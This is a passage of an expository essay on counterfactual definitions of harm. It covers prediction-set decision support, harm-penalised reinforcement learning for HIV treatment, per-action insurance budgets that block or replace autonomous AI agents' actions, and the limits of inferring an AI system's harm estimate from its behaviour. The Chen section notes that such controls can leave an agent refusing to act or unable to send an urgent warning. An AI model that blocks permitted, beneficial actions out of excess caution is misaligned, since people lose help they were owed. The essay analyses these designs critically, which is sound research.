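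Any nonzero weight also requires the number that trials don't supply. Koch and Imai's theorem implies that, with two options and two outcomes, trial data can always determine the better choice only if treating someone the drug would kill counts as exactly as bad as not treating someone it would save. Otherwise, a policymaker needs a rule for choosing when the data give only a range. With λ at 2, the trial shows only that giving the drug scores between 0.14 worse and 0.28 better than withholding it. A policymaker who wants the best worst case withholds it. One who wants to minimise her maximum regret, as Ben-Michael and colleagues propose, gives it, because she could lose 0.28 by withholding it but only 0.14 by giving it. Sarvet and Stensrud count having to choose between such rules against the counterfactual approach, since an interventionist never has to.

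## An advice system compared with the expert working alone

Anyone who builds a definition of harm into software has to choose the default before the software runs. For software that advises an expert, the obvious default is the expert working without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses this default to limit how often an advice system makes an expert's answer worse.

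Their system shortens the list of possible answers. Suppose an expert has to say which of 16 kinds of object a distorted photograph shows. A classifier, a program trained to recognise images, gives each label a score from 0 to 1. The system keeps the label with the highest score and any other that scores at least 1 − t, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expert must then choose one of the labels on the list. If t is 0, only the top label is left and she has no choice. If t is 1, all 16 are left and she is in effect working alone.

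Most advice systems show the expert the classifier's answer and let her decide whether to accept it, which helps only if she can tell when the classifier is right. Making her choose from a list of labels avoids this problem. But if the list leaves out the right label, she can't choose it even if she knows it.

### Right alone, wrong with the system

Straitouri and colleagues define harm case by case. Let R₀ be 1 if the expert is right on her own and 0 if she is wrong, and define Rₜ the same way for when she uses the system with threshold t. The harm is max{0, R₀ − Rₜ}, which is 1 if she is right on her own but wrong with the system, and 0 otherwise.

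| Alone | With the system | Harm | Effect on the number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | None |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | One more |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | One fewer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | None |

The Richens definition makes the same comparison if the default action is to work alone, but it compares the answer the expert gave with the system to the one she would have given without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from the answer she gave alone and consider how the system would have changed it. They argue that their version is more practical because it lets a designer estimate the harm before anyone uses the system.

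This advantage is smaller than it seems. Averaged over all cases, both definitions give the proportion of cases that the expert gets right alone but wrong with the system, so any method for estimating one average also estimates the other. They differ on individual cases. If a doctor using the system misdiagnoses a patient, the Richens definition gives the probability that the doctor would have been right without it, which is what the patient would want to know.

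### Estimating harm from answers given alone

Nobody can watch an expert answer the same question for the first time both with and without the list, so estimating harm requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues consider two, and the stronger is that shortening a list never turns a right answer into a wrong one if the right label stays on it. Under this assumption, harm happens only when the expert would be right alone and the list leaves out the right label. A designer can count these cases by running the classifier on images that experts have already labelled without help.

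No experiment can confirm this assumption, because it concerns two answers from the same expert. It might be false if, say, an expert who would have picked "cat" from 16 labels doubts herself when the list contains only "cat" and "dog".

The weaker assumption is that experts are at least as likely to be right with a shorter list, provided it contains the right label. Experiments can test this, and Straitouri and colleagues found that it held in their data unless the images were too easy. The assumption gives only a range for the harm. The lower limit is the proportion of cases in which the expert is right alone and the right label is missing from the list. The upper limit adds the cases in which she is wrong alone and the right label is on the list, because under the assumption she makes no more errors with such lists than alone.

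The range can be very wide. With one classifier, VGG19, the upper limit on the hardest images was about 23% at every threshold, even with t at 1, when the system changes nothing and does no harm. People working alone also got about 23% of these images wrong.

### Keeping harm under a limit

To keep harm under a chosen limit, the designer collects n cases with known answers that experts have labelled alone. For each threshold, she counts the number k that the system would have harmed under the stronger assumption. Raising the threshold lengthens the lists, so k never goes up. She accepts a threshold if

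(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, she can accept a threshold that harms up to four of them. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next case is also harmed. Straitouri and colleagues adapt this rule from a statistical method called conformal risk control. They prove that it keeps the expected harm in a new case within the limit if that case comes from the same population as the others.

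The guarantee holds only on average, and Straitouri and colleagues point out that the harm could still fall more heavily on some demographic groups than on others.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first has 32,431 answers from 145 people, who worked alone on distorted versions of 1,200 photographs. The team combined these answers with five classifiers at three levels of distortion. They chose thresholds on a random 10% of the images, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. Because the 145 people never used the system, a statistical model predicted which label they would have picked from each list. The second dataset has 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used the system, with VGG19 and the most distorted images.

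| Distortion | People alone | Classifiers alone | Trade-off between accuracy and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 78.4–89.2% | Minimal |
| 95 | 86% | 74.5–88.0% | Minimal |
| 110 | 77.1% | 69.1–84.6% | Clear |

Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. The thresholds the method accepted usually kept harm within the limit of 1% or 5%, but it also rejected some that would have been safe. On the most distorted images, the thresholds that made people most accurate caused harm above the 1% limit. People's actual choices in the second set showed the same trade-off as the predictions, although the accuracy figures differed somewhat.

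These 2024 results come from one collection of photographs of things like bears and bicycles. Straitouri and colleagues say the trade-off needs testing in real applications such as medical diagnosis. They count all wrong answers as equally harmful, but some wrong diagnoses do more harm than others.

### Fifteen errors prevented, eight caused

By the trade-off theorem, the gain in accuracy equals the errors the system prevents minus the errors it causes. The published figures for VGG19 are enough to estimate both. If t is 0, the expert always has to give the classifier's answer, so accuracy on the most distorted images rises from 77.1% to 84.6%, a gain of 7.5 points. At this threshold, the upper limit of about 23% is the sum of the errors caused and prevented. So in every 100 images, the system prevents about 15 errors and causes about 8.

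A limit of 5% rules out this system, however many errors it prevents. It would allow a system that causes four errors and prevents four, which doesn't reduce the total number of errors. A harm-averse agent would instead weigh the errors caused against the errors prevented, and would use the VGG19 system if its harm aversion λ was below about 1. Under a limit, the errors prevented matter only when the designer picks the most accurate of the thresholds that passed.

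The limit also favours whatever is already in place. If a hospital already uses this system and keeping it is the default, removing it would cause about 15 errors in every 100 cases and prevent about 8, so the same 5% limit rules out removal.

### A reference treatment for HIV

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose a series of actions that maximises a total outcome, such as a patient's health over several years. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for harm. In its introductory example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but on average half the patients do worse than they would have done on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and reduces the harm rate to a quarter.

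At each step, their program maximises

outcome − β × harm rate

where β sets the size of the penalty. The harm rate is the proportion of patients in the same condition who would do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action, which the designer fixes in advance. The penalty resembles harm aversion, but it counts the patients harmed and ignores how much each one loses. Li and colleagues also give a version based on the size of the losses, which matches the expected harm in the Richens definition.

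The harm rate depends on how each patient would do under two treatments, so Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation between the two outcomes. If both outcomes are normally distributed, their difference is too, and the harm rate is the probability that this difference is below zero. Suppose a treatment is better than the reference by 1 point on average, and the outcomes under each have a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is 36% if the outcomes are uncorrelated and 31% if the correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, everyone gains exactly 1 point and the harm rate is 0. The data can't show which correlation is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several.

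They applied the method to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The ranges in the table cover correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| How the treatment is chosen | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program with no penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Program with β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2–13.0% |
| Program with β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1–11.3% |
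| Program with β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5–7.7% |
| At random | 3.36 | 33.9% |
| As in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |

With β at 5 or 7, the harm rate is 58–76% lower than with no penalty, but the average outcome is also 13–19% lower. Li and colleagues say the penalty makes treatment much safer without compromising its effectiveness, but a patient might well care about that loss. The estimates are also indirect, because nobody treated patients as the program recommends. Li and colleagues instead reweighted the months in which the recorded treatment happened to match the recommendation. At all three correlations, they report the same harm rate for the program without a penalty, although their formula depends on the correlation, so it's hard to tell how thorough this check was.

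Giving a patient the reference drugs, like any default action, never counts as harm, so the program receives no penalty even if a stronger combination would have helped her more.

Li and colleagues also allow the reference to be an existing treatment policy, so a hospital could update its policy repeatedly and compare each new one with the last. This couldn't produce a circle like the one with the tuberculosis treatments, because each new policy would have to improve the average outcome by more than its harm penalty. But the hospital's final policy could still depend on its first one, as with the antibiotics.

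### A default written into the contract

An operator who pays for the harm an agent causes has a reason to choose a convenient default. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes insuring AI agents one action at a time, under a contract that fixes the default in advance. The scheme covers actions that have outside effects and that the agent can't easily undo, such as payments, emails and database changes. For each of these, the contract sets the default as the action that commits the agent to the least while preserving its intent.

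| Action | Default in the contract |
|---|---|
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Pay an invoice | Draft the payment for approval |
| Execute a trade | Make a simulated trade |
| Delete a database table | Log the proposed change |

The price of an action is

max{0, risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the default}

where a risk measure turns the possible losses into a single figure. If operators could pick the default after seeing the price, they would choose whichever made the action look cheapest. Operators might also split one large payment into many small ones, so within a unit defined by the contract the price depends on total exposure, and splitting the payment saves nothing.

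Each agent starts with a budget. Before an action, the software makes a cautious estimate of the action's price and subtracts the estimate from the budget. If not enough is left, the software blocks the action, replaces it with the default or asks a person. An agent with a budget of 100 could take actions priced at 30 and 50, but not a third priced at 40. Chen proves that, if the estimates are high enough with a given probability, the total price of the agent's actions stays within the budget with at least that probability.

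The Richens definition compares outcomes for each patient and then averages. Chen's formula combines all the possible outcomes first and then takes the difference, so the losses an action prevents offset the losses it causes. If each death is a loss of 1, treatment 2 reduces the chance of a loss from 50% to 20%, so Chen's formula gives it a price of 0 even though it kills some patients who would have lived without it.

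Reducing risk with one action doesn't offset the risk of another. Chen states that the scheme gives no credit for actions that reduce risk, so an agent that stops a fraudulent transfer adds nothing to its budget. Saving an email as a draft uses none of the budget, even if the email was an urgent warning. Sending the warning should use none either, because it reduces the expected loss, but a cautious estimate might still lead to a deduction, and an agent with little budget left might then be unable to send it.

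Chen's paper is theoretical and doesn't claim that the scheme leads to better outcomes. An agent with no safer alternative might refuse to act. In a companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), Chen tests the scheme by measuring how much the software lets agents do at each level of reserve capital. In every setting, the software blocked actions when reserves were low and allowed more as reserves grew.

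### Inferring an AI system's estimate of harm

In these three schemes, a designer or a contract specifies how to measure harm. An AI system might also have its own implicit estimate of the harm its decisions cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much of this estimate an observer could infer from the system's behaviour.

They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal causal model, and that it chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the system. The observer sees each decision, its circumstances and its result, which for harm is either good or bad.

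Under these assumptions, the system's behaviour puts bounds on its estimate of harm but doesn't reveal the exact value. Suppose a medical AI system gives a drug with the same survival rate as treatments 1 and 2. The system might take the drug to be either treatment, and its estimate of the harm could be from 0 to 20%, the same range a trial would give.

A system that maximises expected utility would give the drug in either case, so an observer couldn't tell from its choices which model it has. An observer could learn more from a harm-averse system, because it might withhold treatment 2 but not treatment 1, but would still have to know how much weight the system gave to harm.

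Bellot and colleagues also consider weaker assumptions, such as a model that is only approximately right, or a system that pursues something correlated with the utility that the observer measures. More internal models are then consistent with the same behaviour, so the limits widen.

The observer also has to choose the baseline. One system might measure harm against no treatment, and another against the clinical guideline. If both maximise expected utility, they could make the same decisions but give different estimates of the harm they do.
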